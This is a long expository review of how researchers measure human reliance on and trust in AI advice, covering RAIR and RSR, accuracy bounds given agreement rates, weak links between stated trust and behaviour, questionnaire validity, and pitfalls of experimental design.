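Schemmer and colleagues chose 16 reviews so that their AI, normally 86% accurate, was right on only half of them. They picked four fake reviews that it caught, four fake reviews that it missed, four genuine reviews that it recognised and four that it wrongly called fake. They had a good reason, because 16 typical reviews would have included only about two AI errors, far too few to measure RSR. But the selection also affected the accuracy results, in which advice made people who saw no explanations slightly less accurate.

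Suppose those people had switched at the same rates on typical reviews, started from 55% accuracy and made errors independently of the AI's. Only the AI would have been right on about 39 reviews in 100, and only the person on about 8. The advice would have raised their accuracy to about 64%. The advantage of showing explanations would have grown from about 1.4 percentage points on the selected reviews to about 3.4 on typical ones. These are rough estimates, and advice on typical reviews may be easier or harder to judge. Still, much of the apparent harm from the advice seems to come from how the reviews were selected.

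In *Beyond AI advice*, a second person broke ties, and the mix of cases also determined how well this worked. Tie-breaking was 10.4 points more accurate than giving advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The average rates at which people sided with the AI imply that tie-breaking would be less accurate than giving advice if the AI were right in fewer than about 47% of disagreements.

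### What a given amount of reliance allows

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how reliance and accuracy limit each other in general. They consider tasks with two possible answers and an AI that is right more than half the time. The design is concurrent, so there are no first answers. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy and *A* the share of its advice that people follow, which is the agreement rate. Both are percentages. Their result has three cases, but it reduces to two formulas:

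lowest possible accuracy = |*A* + *p* − 100|

highest possible accuracy = 100 − |*A* − *p*|

The AI is 80% accurate. X's users follow 92% of its advice, so their accuracy must be between 72% and 88%. Y's users follow 79%, so theirs could be anywhere from 59% to 99%. Users can reach 100% accuracy only if the share of advice they follow (*A*) equals the AI's accuracy (*p*) and the advice they reject is exactly the advice that is wrong.

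Every time someone overrides wrong advice she gains a right answer, and every time she overrides right advice she loses one. So

final accuracy = *p* + (overrides of wrong advice) − (overrides of right advice)

For X this is 80 + 3 − 5 = 78, and for Y it is 80 + 8 − 13 = 75. People beat the AI only if more than half of their overrides are justified, which is impossible if they override too often, because the AI doesn't make enough mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if an AI is right *p*% of the time, anyone who follows less than (2*p* − 100)% of its advice must do worse than the AI. This threshold is 60% for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. People who follow more than the threshold can still beat the AI, unless they follow all of its advice.

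If people can't tell right advice from wrong at all, their expected accuracy is a straight line:

expected accuracy = (100 − *p*) + (2*p* − 100) × *A* ÷ 100

For the 80% accurate AI, this is 20 + 0.6*A*, so each extra percentage point of reliance adds 0.6 points of accuracy. An intervention that raised reliance from 79% to 92% would raise accuracy from 67.4% to 75.2%, even if people were still choosing blindly. On average, they could never do better than the AI, and could equal it only by following all its advice. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has helped people judge advice, unless the researcher also reports how much more they followed it.

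In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations may have raised the score for appropriate reliance in this way. When the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not significant.

The random line needs careful use, because following more of the AI's advice doesn't always help, even when the AI is right more than half the time. With the 25 and the 10 swapped, the AI is still right on 65 reviews in 100, but a person who ignores it gets 80 right. If she switches at random when they disagree, she is more likely to lose a right answer than to gain one. The line describes people who can't tell right advice from wrong, and someone who is good at the task can partly tell just by comparing the advice with her own answer.

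For the same reason, someone who never looks at the AI's answers can score above the line. In the original 100 reviews, her answers match the AI's on 65 and are right on 65, while someone who followed 65% of the advice at random would get 59 right on average. This is why the random figures for X and Y are lower here (75.2 and 67.4) than in the two-stage comparison (76.6 and 71), which made random choices only where the person and the AI disagreed.

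Two interventions can also raise accuracy by the same amount when one reduces reliance and the other increases it. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow half the advice of a 70% accurate AI at random and are right 50% of the time. One kind of explanation cuts their reliance to 30% and another raises it to 90%, and accuracy rises to 60% with both. With the first, all the advice they follow is right, but they also reject 40 right answers in every 100. With the second, they override only 10 answers in every 100, but the AI was right on all 10. The first group can judge advice but is far too suspicious of it. The second group improved only because it followed more advice, and would reach 70% accuracy if it never overrode the AI.

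Schoeffer and colleagues call it over-reliance when *A* is greater than *p*, and under-reliance when *A* is smaller. These labels can suggest the wrong remedy. Schoeffer and colleagues applied them to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which people who saw static explanations followed 85.9% of the advice of an AI that was right about 67.4% of the time. This counts as over-reliance, but people were right only 61.5% of the time, because they overrode right advice in 10.0% of cases and wrong advice in 4.1%. They would have gained about six points by following all the advice. Following less of it would have helped only if they had learned which advice to reject. X's users also "over-rely", by 12 points, and would still do better by relying more.

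To measure how well people choose at a given level of reliance, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, *Q*, that runs from 0 for the lowest possible accuracy to 1 for the highest:

*Q* = (actual accuracy − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

X's users score (78 − 72) ÷ 16, or 0.38, and Y's users score (75 − 59) ÷ 40, or 0.40. The two groups choose almost equally well on this measure, though Y's *d*′ is more than twice X's.

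*Q* is meant to allow comparisons between studies, but blind following doesn't always get the same *Q*. It scores 0.5 when people follow half the advice, but only about 0.2 at the reliance levels of X and Y. *Q* was 0.29 with static explanations in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, and 0.53 without explanations in one by Schoeffer and colleagues. By the formulas above, blind following would have scored about 0.33 in the first and 0.43 in the second. So the people in the second experiment seem to have chosen better, but part of the gap between 0.29 and 0.53 arises because blind following would also have scored higher there.

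All these comparisons treat the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. When one is worse than the other, Schoeffer and colleagues suggest F-scores, which combine the share of followed advice that was right with the share of right advice that people followed. When the two shares have equal weight, X scores 87% and Y 84%. F₀.₅, which gives more weight to avoiding wrong advice, reverses the ranking, with X at 83.7% and Y at 84.6%. A direct count of harm may be easier to interpret. X's users follow 5 more pieces of wrong advice than Y's users and reject 8 fewer pieces of right advice, so Y does less harm if following wrong advice is more than 1.6 times as bad as rejecting right advice.

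Luck can also make people seem to improve on an AI's decisions. Suppose an AI is right on 7 cases out of 10, and a participant follows it on 7 cases picked at random. She will beat it if at least 6 of those 7 are cases it got right, which has a chance of about 18%. More trials don't always remove the problem. Schoeffer and colleagues put the chance of beating the AI at about 31% when it is right on 60 of 100 cases and a person who can't recognise its mistakes follows it on 95 chosen at random.

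## Whether stated trust predicts reliance

The logs from interfaces X and Y don't show what their users thought of the AI. If stated trust predicted reliance closely, a researcher could record one and infer the other. But in the calorie experiment, one explanation did best on the trust meter and a different one did best on people's choices. Other researchers who recorded both measures have also found that stated trust can fail to predict reliance.

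### Beliefs that changed when behaviour didn't

Mehrotra and colleagues describe an early experiment from *Is knowing more really better?* (Bauhs and Cooke, 1994), in which information about an expert system improved people's calibration but barely changed their willingness to take its advice.

These two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the system is right 70% of the time, and half the people start out thinking it is right 50% of the time and the other half 90%. If the information brings everyone's estimate to 70%, calibration becomes perfect but average confidence stays the same, so average willingness to take advice may not change either. To find out whether behaviour failed to follow belief, a researcher would have to check whether the people who became more confident also took more advice.

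In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, by contrast, trust and use improved together. Some participants received background information about an automated aid for screening luggage, including a warning that it was new and unproven. They trusted the aid more and used it better than participants who received no information. One improvement need not have caused the other, because people who know what an aid does may find it easier to use, however much they trust it.

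### Comparing different people

In 1996 Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. Operators used automation they trusted and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. Muir and Moray concluded that trust ratings could help predict how people would divide work with a machine.

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) tested this more widely by reviewing 14 articles. It averaged the correlations between questionnaire ratings of trust and how often people used the automation or agreed with it, excluding studies that recorded only how closely people monitored it. The average was .15, where 0 would mean that ratings don't predict behaviour at all and 1 that they predict it perfectly. Differences in trust therefore accounted for only about 2% of the differences in behaviour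 (.15 squared). *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) also found a low average correlation across people.

The individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, and 8 of the 25 were negative. The .71 came from Muir and Moray and was based on only six people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .97. Another correlation from the same paper, also based on six people, was −.16.

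The relationship between trust and behaviour also depends on the type of behaviour. Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance in a narrower sense, which is taking no action when it is silent. Two of the articles in Patton's review, one by Huegli and colleagues and one by Davenport and Bustamante, reported both. All four of their correlations between trust and compliance were negative, and all four between trust and this narrower reliance were positive. The correlations were small, and chance could explain most of them. Still, a researcher who used compliance to measure trust in these studies would have tended slightly to rank people who reported more trust below those who reported less.

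Trust and behaviour agree better when the automation's reliability changes. Patton found that both tended to rise when experimenters made the automation more reliable and fall when they made it less reliable. Patton and Wickens add that trust ratings rose twice as fast as use of the automation, though that ratio depends on how a researcher puts the two on a common scale. People who are slow to change their behaviour aren't always making a mistake, since they may have had little reason to change it, as in the X-ray experiment by Merritt and colleagues.

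### Following the same people over time

Stated trust and reliance can be weakly correlated across people but strongly linked within each person. Suppose one participant's trust rises from 3 to 5 out of 10, and her switch rate rises from 60% to 70%. Another's trust rises from 6 to 8, and her switch rate rises from 40% to 50%. Each relies on the AI more as her trust rises, but the second participant reports more trust than the first and relies on the AI less. Their ratings are useful for tracking changes in each participant's reliance, but not for comparing the two participants.

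*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tracked changes in trust by having participants rate their trust in a simulated AI from 0 to 10 after every trial. Members of the public answered 30 school science questions, and doctors made 30 diagnoses from descriptions of symptoms. On each trial, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, answered again, and learned which answers were right before rating their trust.

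Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the trials in which participants initially disagreed with the AI by the participant's previous trust rating. Each group's trust level correlated with how often its participants switched to the AI's answer, at between .80 and .95 in the three versions of the experiment. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

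These correlations look far stronger than Patton's, but much of the difference comes from averaging. If the switch rate rose steadily from 20% at a trust level of 0 to 70% at a level of 10, and all 11 levels were equally common, trust level and average switch rate would correlate perfectly. The correlation between trust and single decisions would be only about .32, because people at every level would sometimes switch and sometimes not. Grouping the trials also mixes changes within a person with differences between people. The same pattern would appear if some people always rated the AI highly and always followed it, or if everyone's trust and switching rose and fell together.

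The ratings did prove useful for deciding when to help people. In one test, participants answered science questions with advice from a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. When their trust was below 5, they also saw an argument for the model's answer, and when it was above 8 they saw an argument for the other answer, if the model had produced one. The table compares them with people who saw no arguments:

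| | No arguments | Arguments chosen by trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice followed when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

In related experiments with the simulated AI, using people's trust ratings to decide when to show arguments generally worked better than always showing them. This suggests that the ratings help predict the next decision. However, no group saw the same number of arguments at random times, so people may have paid more attention to the arguments because they were rare.

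Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the record of earlier trials, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five. Estimates from their five methods correlated between .25 and .51 with people's trust ratings on new data. A researcher therefore can't easily work out from these records how much someone trusts an AI.

### Why people don't act on their trust

Stated trust can fail to predict reliance partly because people compare the system with themselves. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Hammer and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1994 study by Lee and Moray in which operators did not use automation if they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. If two people both rate their trust in a system at 70 out of 100, the one who rates her confidence in herself at 50 may therefore use it, while the one who rates hers at 90 may not.

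Patton's own experiments support this. In a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves. The same was true when people had to detect hostile ships, although Patton collected the trust and self-confidence ratings only at the end of that task. In a third experiment, people's use of the automation also depended on how demanding they found the work.

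An overloaded person may have to depend on a system whether or not she trusts it. In an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues, which Patton reviewed, people trusted the automation less as their workload increased, but spent less time looking at the automated task. In another, by Zhang and Yang, extra work reduced the time people spent looking but did not change their trust.

These results cast some doubt on Patton's suggestion that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The suggestion assumes that people check a system less when they trust it more. The average correlation of −.31 is consistent with this, but that average comes from three correlations from samples of 35 and 6 people, and Karpinsky and colleagues found less checking where there was less trust.

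Responsibility for a decision can also make people's reliance differ from their trust. A doctor may follow an AI she distrusts because she would have to justify overriding it, or reject advice from one she trusts because she alone would answer for a mistake. Patton also cites Hoff and Bashir's theory, in which trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to choose or can't tell how much the automation is helping them.

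A single trust rating may predict reliance poorly even for someone who always acts on her beliefs, because she may trust the AI more in some cases than in others. In *You complete me*, Zhang, Lee and Carter (2022) had people identify objects with an AI assistant whose expertise ranged from the same as theirs to exactly complementary. Suppose a complementary assistant is excellent on flowers and poor on birds, and the participant knows birds well. She may rate her trust in it at 6 out of 10, yet switch to its answer in 90% of disagreements about flowers and 10% of those about birds. Nobody could predict this pattern from the overall rating, but a separate rating for each kind of object would predict it much better.

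Finally, the data may contain too little variation, or too much noise, to show a link. If an AI is so good that everyone switches in every disagreement, differences in trust have nothing to predict. When people do differ, a switch rate based on a handful of trials measures the difference badly. The usual correction is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*q*₁ × *q*₂)

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the shares of the variation in ratings and in switch rates that reflect real differences between people.

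In a hypothetical experiment with eight disagreements per person, people's true switch rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Chance adds a standard deviation of about 17 points, so *q*₂ is about 0.44. If *q*₁ is 0.8, a perfect correlation would appear as about .59, and an observed correlation of .15 would correspond to a true correlation of about .25. Noise can therefore lower the observed correlation, but the true correlation in this example would still be weak.

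### How good the questionnaires are

Flaws in the questionnaires could also explain why stated trust only weakly predicts reliance. In the most cited one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive", from 1 to 7. It has several names, including the Trust in Automated Systems Survey and the Trust in Automation Scale.

Expert reviewers for a database of scales at George Mason University have raised doubts about how Jian and colleagues built their trust scale. Jian and colleagues started from words that people associate with trust but, the reviewers note, did not report how they turned those words into statements. The reviewers also found it unclear whether the team had ever tested the statements, and considered its statistical analysis non-standard.

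Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. The skew matters most to a researcher who wants to know whether trust is too high, because part of a score of 5 out of 7 may come from the form. It matters less when comparing two systems on the same form, provided the skew affects both equally.

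In 2025, McGrath, Lack and colleagues noted in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* that nobody had yet validated the scale comprehensively. They tested it and a short form in two studies covering a range of AI applications. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) points out that researchers can easily undermine even a well-validated scale by altering parts of it. If they drop or reword statements, they can't assume that the earlier validation still holds. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), novice researchers also tend to write their own questions without validating them, and may end up measuring a different aspect of trust from the one they intended.

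Researchers also dispute whether trust and distrust are two ends of one scale. Visser and colleagues argue for treating them as separate, and cite a 2023 preprint by Scharowski and Perrig that also argues for considering both in research on explainable AI. A questionnaire might have equal numbers of trust and distrust statements, each rated from 1 to 7. A participant who gives every statement a 6 has high hopes for the system but is also wary of it. Another gives every statement a 2 because she has neither hopes nor fears. If the researcher reverses the distrust ratings and takes the average, both participants score 4. They may well behave differently, since the first has reasons both to use the system and to check it, but their identical scores couldn't predict this. Visser and colleagues concede that the two-dimensional view still has little empirical support.

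Some apparent evidence that ratings predict reliance compares one questionnaire answer with another. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), people who supervised a robot rated both their trust in it and their reliance on it. The best-fitting line was

stated reliance = 0.63 × stated trust + 3.27

so people who rated their trust 4 points higher rated their reliance about 2.5 points higher. But someone who tends to tick high numbers will do so on both questions, and what people say about their reliance may differ from what they do.

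### Which measure is at fault

A correlation is symmetrical, so a value of .15 can't show whether the ratings or the behaviour is the poorer measure of trust. Critics of questionnaires can argue that designers need to know what people will do, and that ratings explain very little of it. Defenders can reply that Lee and See expected trust to guide reliance, not to determine it. If so, even a perfect questionnaire could correlate weakly with behaviour, because workload, self-confidence and responsibility also affect behaviour.

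Patton adds that trust matters even when it doesn't change how often people depend on automation. Two operators may depend on the same automation equally often because they are too busy to do otherwise. The one who trusts it can concentrate on her other work, while the one who doesn't may feel more stress and keep checking it, a difference that their rate of use doesn't show.

The evidence so far supports treating trust and reliance as separate things more than it supports discarding either measure. Trust ratings change with a system's reliability and help predict when a person will accept its advice, but they are poor at identifying which people rely on it most. It is therefore risky to draw conclusions about trust from a high switch rate, or about reliance from a high trust rating.

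Experimenters could learn more by changing one thing at a time. In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced over-reliance by raising the bonus for a right answer. If they had also asked for trust ratings and found no change, that would show that reliance can change while trust stays the same. If a trivial change, such as reordering the questionnaire's statements, changed the ratings but not people's estimates of the AI's accuracy or their use of its advice, that would be evidence against the questionnaire.

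Another test is whether trust ratings predict what people do when circumstances change. Suppose two groups follow an AI equally often under time pressure, but only one says it trusts the AI. When the pressure ends, the distrustful group should start to override the AI more often. If it does, the ratings provided information that a log of their choices couldn't. If both groups still behave alike, a designer could leave out the questionnaire.

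In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment that could separate several of these influences. About 100 people will sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with help from a robot called Otto, and can change at any time how much of the work they give it. Otto always sorts correctly but misses some pieces, and its capability will be 20%, 50% or 80% in each round. After every 20 pieces, players will report how much they trust Otto and their own ability. The belt will run at a speed that would let each player sort about 80% of the pieces alone.

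Because each player will work with Otto at all three levels, the researchers can separate changes within a person from differences between people. If players give Otto more work soon after their trust in it overtakes their trust in themselves, the ratings measure something that guides behaviour. If the share of work they give Otto depends only on its capability, whatever their ratings, the case for using questionnaires to predict reliance will be much weaker.

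## How published findings change with the measure and the set-up

Goroza and colleagues plan to record both what people say about their trust and what they do. But about two-thirds of the papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed measured only one of these, so those papers could not have revealed a difference between the two.

### What researchers chose to count

Researchers who study behaviour also disagree about which behaviour matters. Raees and Papangelis assigned 10 of their 22 papers to the traditional view, 10 to the appropriateness view and 2 to the dominance view. The papers reported these measures:

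| Measure | Papers out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 |
| Accuracy among initial disagreements | 5 |

Raees and Papangelis also list the measures each paper reported, and their lists show that papers seldom use the two main views together. Only two of the 22 papers reported both over-reliance and RAIR. Five reported over-reliance without under-reliance, and only one of those five also reported RAIR. In the other four, readers can't see directly whether an intervention that reduced over-reliance also led people to reject more correct advice.

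In the 96 papers on calibration that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, the most common test was whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues advise against such relative measures, which can't reveal over-trust or under-trust. In some experiments, people overrated unreliable systems and underrated reliable ones, but they would still have passed this test if they rated the reliable systems higher.

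Eighteen of the 96 papers included a measure of reliance, which researchers could compare with an ideal level.

### Do explanations help?

Wischnewski and colleagues report that some experimenters found that explanations improved calibration, while others found no effect. In one experiment, explanations helped only when the system was unreliable. Raees and Papangelis report similarly mixed results for interventions in general, with a positive effect on appropriate reliance in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six.

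The findings vary partly because the tasks and explanations differed, and partly because of the measures. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing as a positive influence, citing the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which it reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient. Cognitive forcing did not improve people's decisions overall, so a reviewer who counted only final accuracy would have recorded no effect.

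Walter (2024), in *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, randomly assigned 126 people to different versions of an image-classification task. Explanations shown alongside confidence scores raised RSR, so people more often kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. But they also lowered RAIR, so people less often accepted a correction when the AI was right. Whether the explanations appear to help therefore depends on which measure a researcher reports.

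Walter concludes that such explanations can reduce over-reliance but risk causing under-reliance. People have become better at judging advice only if RSR rises by more than RAIR falls; otherwise they have just become less willing to switch. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, explanations raised RAIR and barely changed RSR. An author who reported only the ratio that rose could summarise either experiment as "explanations improve appropriate reliance".

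Explanations can also improve accuracy without reducing over-reliance. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (2023), explanations did not reduce the aspect of automation bias under study, and sometimes increased it, but they often made decisions more accurate, and people finished sooner. For example, suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. If an explanation leads people to follow 8 more of its right answers and 2 more of its wrong ones, over-reliance rises, but accuracy may still improve by up to 6 points.

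*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly found that explanations raised the score for appropriate reliance but not the share of wrong advice that people overrode.

### One tutorial, several verdicts

*Knowing About Knowing*, by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, reports enough measures to show how much the findings depend on which measure is used. The researchers suspected that people who overestimate their own ability would reject good advice, and that a tutorial could correct this. Their 249 participants answered logic questions with four options each, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Everyone answered a batch of six questions, then four more, then another batch of six. The AI was right on four questions in each batch of six.

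For half the participants, the four questions in the middle were a tutorial that gave the correct answer and explained any mistake the participant had made. Half also saw explanations throughout, which highlighted the passages that had most influenced the AI. After each batch of six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right. The researchers called people underestimators if their first estimate was below their real score, and overestimators if it was above.

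The tutorial reached 37 underestimators and 50 overestimators. Their average scores before and after it were:

| Measure | Underestimators before | Underestimators after | Overestimators before | Overestimators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Agreement rate | 68% | 70% | 60% | 57% |
| Switch rate | 47% | 48% | 31% | 36% |
| Accuracy among initial disagreements | 68% | 44% | 27% | 41% |
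| RAIR | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| RSR | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

The researchers required a *p*-value below .0125, because they were testing four hypotheses. By that standard, the tutorial significantly lowered the underestimators' accuracy, RAIR and RSR, while the overestimators' gains fell just short. Here is what they could have concluded from one measure at a time:

- From the agreement or switch rate, the tutorial had no significant effect on either group.
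- From RAIR or RSR, it harmed the underestimators and may have helped the overestimators.
- From people's estimates of their own scores, it was a success, because the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.
- From the trust questionnaire, it did nothing, since average trust went from 3.00 to 3.02 out of 5.

The underestimators' behaviour changed in two large ways that their switch rate did not show. They accepted fewer corrections (RAIR fell by 23 points), which lowered the rate, and gave up more right answers (RSR fell by 42 points), which raised it. These effects would cancel out if disagreements in which only the AI was right were about 1.8 times as common as those in which only the participant was right.

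The researchers also used the second batch to compare everyone who had seen the tutorial with everyone who had not. They found no significant effect on any measure, possibly because harm to one group cancelled out benefit to the other. At the more usual significance threshold of .05, they would have reported an effect on RAIR (*p* = .031) but none on accuracy (*p* = .122) or RSR (*p* = .652).

The explanations, which were highlighted passages, made no significant difference on any measure. This is stronger evidence against this kind of explanation than a null result on one measure would have been.

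### An effect or a run of luck

Luck could also explain the apparent harm to underestimators. People could count as underestimators because they had a lucky first batch, and their luck would probably not last.

Suppose every participant had a 57% chance of getting each question right, which was roughly the average accuracy in the experiment, and the tutorial had no effect. Suppose also that everyone guessed their own score was 3 out of 6. Anyone who scored 4 or more would count as an underestimator. These people would average 74% in the first batch and 57% in the second. In the actual experiment, the underestimators went from 73% to 55%.

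Luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. In this simple model, overestimators would rise from 29% to 57%, but the real overestimators rose only from 46% to 51%, which suggests that people also differed in ability. Still, the before-and-after tests covered only people who had seen the tutorial, so they can't separate the tutorial's effect from a return to normal. A better test would compare underestimators who saw the tutorial with those who didn't.

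Sorting people by their scores can also distort RAIR and RSR. In the first batch, overestimators had a RAIR of 27% and an RSR of 27%, which gives a discrimination of −46 points, much worse than switching at random. This score probably reflects how the researchers selected the group rather than a real tendency to follow wrong advice. They chose people partly because their final answers were wrong, and wrong final answers lower both ratios.

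### Answering first or seeing the advice at once

Almost everything we know about RAIR and RSR comes from people who had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, because a concurrent design can't record whether someone changed their answer.

Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as two-stage experiments do, may change how much they rely on the AI. Buçinca and colleagues used this step as a form of cognitive forcing, and in the experiment on predicting arrests it seems to have brought people's overall reliance closer to the ideal rate. A two-stage experiment may therefore underestimate over-reliance in an office where people see the AI's answer as soon as they open a file.

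Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to the two designs, but they have to compare the groups on measures that both designs provide, such as final accuracy, rather than on RAIR or RSR.

Small precautions can also change the findings. To discourage careless answers, *Knowing About Knowing* disabled the submit button for the first 30 seconds of every question. Buçinca and colleagues had used a 30-second wait for the AI's suggestion as a method of cognitive forcing. The two delays come at different points, but either may encourage thought. *Knowing About Knowing* also excluded 65 of its 314 recruits for failing at least one attention check. This is good practice for getting clean data, but it removes the people most likely to accept advice without reading it, and such people will still be among the users when a company installs the system.

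### Too few mistakes to measure

RSR is calculated from trials in which the participant is right and the AI is wrong, and a very accurate AI leaves few of these. If a participant has four such trials and keeps her right answer in three, her RSR is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated with the exact method for proportions, runs from 19% to 99%. She could be someone who gives in most of the time or almost never. If she kept her right answer in 30 of 40 trials, the interval would be 59% to 87%.

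The number of trials needed to estimate RSR to within a margin *w* is roughly

trials needed = 1.96² × RSR × (1 − RSR) ÷ *w*²

For an RSR of about 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.01, or about 81. If people are right on 60% of questions and their errors are independent of the AI's, the number of questions grows quickly as the AI improves:

| AI accuracy | Useful trials per 100 questions | Questions needed |
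|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 270 |
| 80% | 12 | 675 |
| 95% | 3 | 2,700 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 13,500 |

In practice, the AI's mistakes often fall on questions that are hard for people too, so the real numbers may be higher.

Giving the same questions to many participants solves only part of the problem. If 135 people answer 20 questions, and the AI is wrong on one of them, about 81 people will be right on that question. The margin of error will look acceptable, but all 81 trials concern the same mistake. RSR will be high if that mistake is obvious and low if it is subtle. To learn how people respond to the AI's mistakes in general, researchers need many different mistakes as well as many participants.

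Researchers often include more AI errors than would occur naturally, which changes measured accuracy and over-reliance even if people's habits stay the same. It can also make sensible behaviour look careless. A participant who knows that the AI is normally 90% accurate, and reasonably follows it every time, will score only 50% if the researcher has picked cases so that the AI is wrong on half of them. Reporting the AI's normal accuracy, its accuracy on the chosen cases, and what participants knew about both would help readers interpret such a score.

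Even with extra errors, each person may see too few. *Knowing About Knowing* included only two questions per batch on which the AI was wrong. One person's RSR for a batch could be only 0%, 50% or 100%, or undefined if they got neither question right on their own. Researchers have to decide how to treat people who have no score. Suppose 60 people have an average RSR of 70% and another 40 have no relevant trial. The average is 70% if the 40 are left out, 42% if they are counted as 0%, and 82% if they are counted as 100%. Pooling everyone's trials before dividing avoids the problem, but gives more weight to people with more relevant trials.

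### The order of errors and feedback

People who see the same AI errors in a different order may respond differently. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group used a system whose reliability fell from 100% to 80%, while a second group used one that was 80% reliable throughout. The first group judged their system less reliable than the second group did, although it made fewer errors overall. A researcher who puts all the AI's mistakes near the end may therefore record lower trust than one who spreads them out, particularly if the questionnaire comes right after the last trial.

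People can respond to a change in reliability only if they can tell when the AI is wrong. In many tasks they need feedback to know this. The survey reports mixed results on whether feedback improves calibration. One experiment found that telling people how they or the system had performed had no effect, while others found a benefit.

Feedback also has to give a fair picture of the AI. In the tutorial of *Knowing About Knowing*, the AI was right on two of the four questions, compared with four of six in each main batch, so anyone who took the tutorial as typical would have underestimated the AI. The researchers suggest that seeing the AI's errors may have put some people off it, and a tutorial that overstates the AI's error rate would make this more likely.

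### Does anything depend on the answer?

Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) warn in *On the Way to Improving Experimental Protocols to Evaluate Users' Trust* that some experiments may have measured confidence, distrust or reliance under the name of trust. They reviewed 83 papers on AI-assisted decisions and found that researchers had not fully built in three elements that theory says trust contains: vulnerability, positive expectations and an attitude. Vulnerability is limited in online experiments, for example, because a participant who follows wrong advice usually loses only a few pence.

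Lee and See's definition makes vulnerability part of trust, so Vereschak and colleagues recommend giving participants something to lose and checking whether they are likely to behave realistically. They also recommend calling measures such as agreement rates "trust-related behavioral measures", so that readers don't mistake behaviour for the attitude of trust.

Bonuses are the usual remedy, but they can be too small to matter or reward the wrong thing. In *Knowing About Knowing*, participants earned £0.10 for each right answer, which the researchers intended as a source of vulnerability. Someone who copied the AI on all 12 questions in the two main batches would have earned 80p, while the average participant earned about 68p. The bonus may have encouraged some people to work harder, but because copying paid more and took less effort, it also gave participants a good reason to rely on the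 AI without thinking.

Findings differ on how much stakes matter. Yin and colleagues found that a bonus made no significant difference to how often people followed a model's predictions in a speed-dating task. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a larger bonus reduced over-reliance on hard mazes. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment on detecting fake websites, in which people thought a system less trustworthy when mistakes would have worse consequences. These results could all be right. A larger bonus gave people a reason to work harder, which could prevent mistakes in the maze task but may not have helped much in the speed-dating task.

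The argument about vulnerability weakens claims about trust more than claims about reliance, because a person who follows wrong advice has relied on it even if she loses nothing by doing so. But even a correct measure of reliance may not predict what she would do when more was at stake. Experimenters can't ethically expose people to a real misdiagnosis, and Vereschak and colleagues leave open whether virtual consequences can replace real ones. Testing the same interface at several levels of reward would at least show whether the results are sensitive to stakes.

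### Experts and lay people

Lay people and experts can need opposite advice about the same AI. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, a lay person 60% and an expert 90%, all with independent errors:

| In 100 cases | Lay person | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right | 32 | 8 |
| Only the person is right | 12 | 18 |
| AI right, as a share of these disagreements | 73% | 31% |

If neither the lay person nor the expert can tell which advice is wrong, the lay person should always switch to the AI's answer and the expert never should. A switch rate of 50% is then too low for the lay person and too high for the expert. An interface that makes people more sceptical of the advice would harm the lay person and help the expert, so a result from crowd workers could mislead a hospital.

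Researchers seldom study trust in AI with expert participants. Only 2 of the 22 papers reviewed by Raees and Papangelis had participants with relevant expertise, and about half acknowledge their use of lay participants as a limitation. In the calibration papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, 29 laboratory studies explicitly recruited students and only 8 recruited experts. They found no field studies. One study in their survey found that experts were generally less willing than lay users to rely on automation, which would be reasonable if the experts were better at the task.

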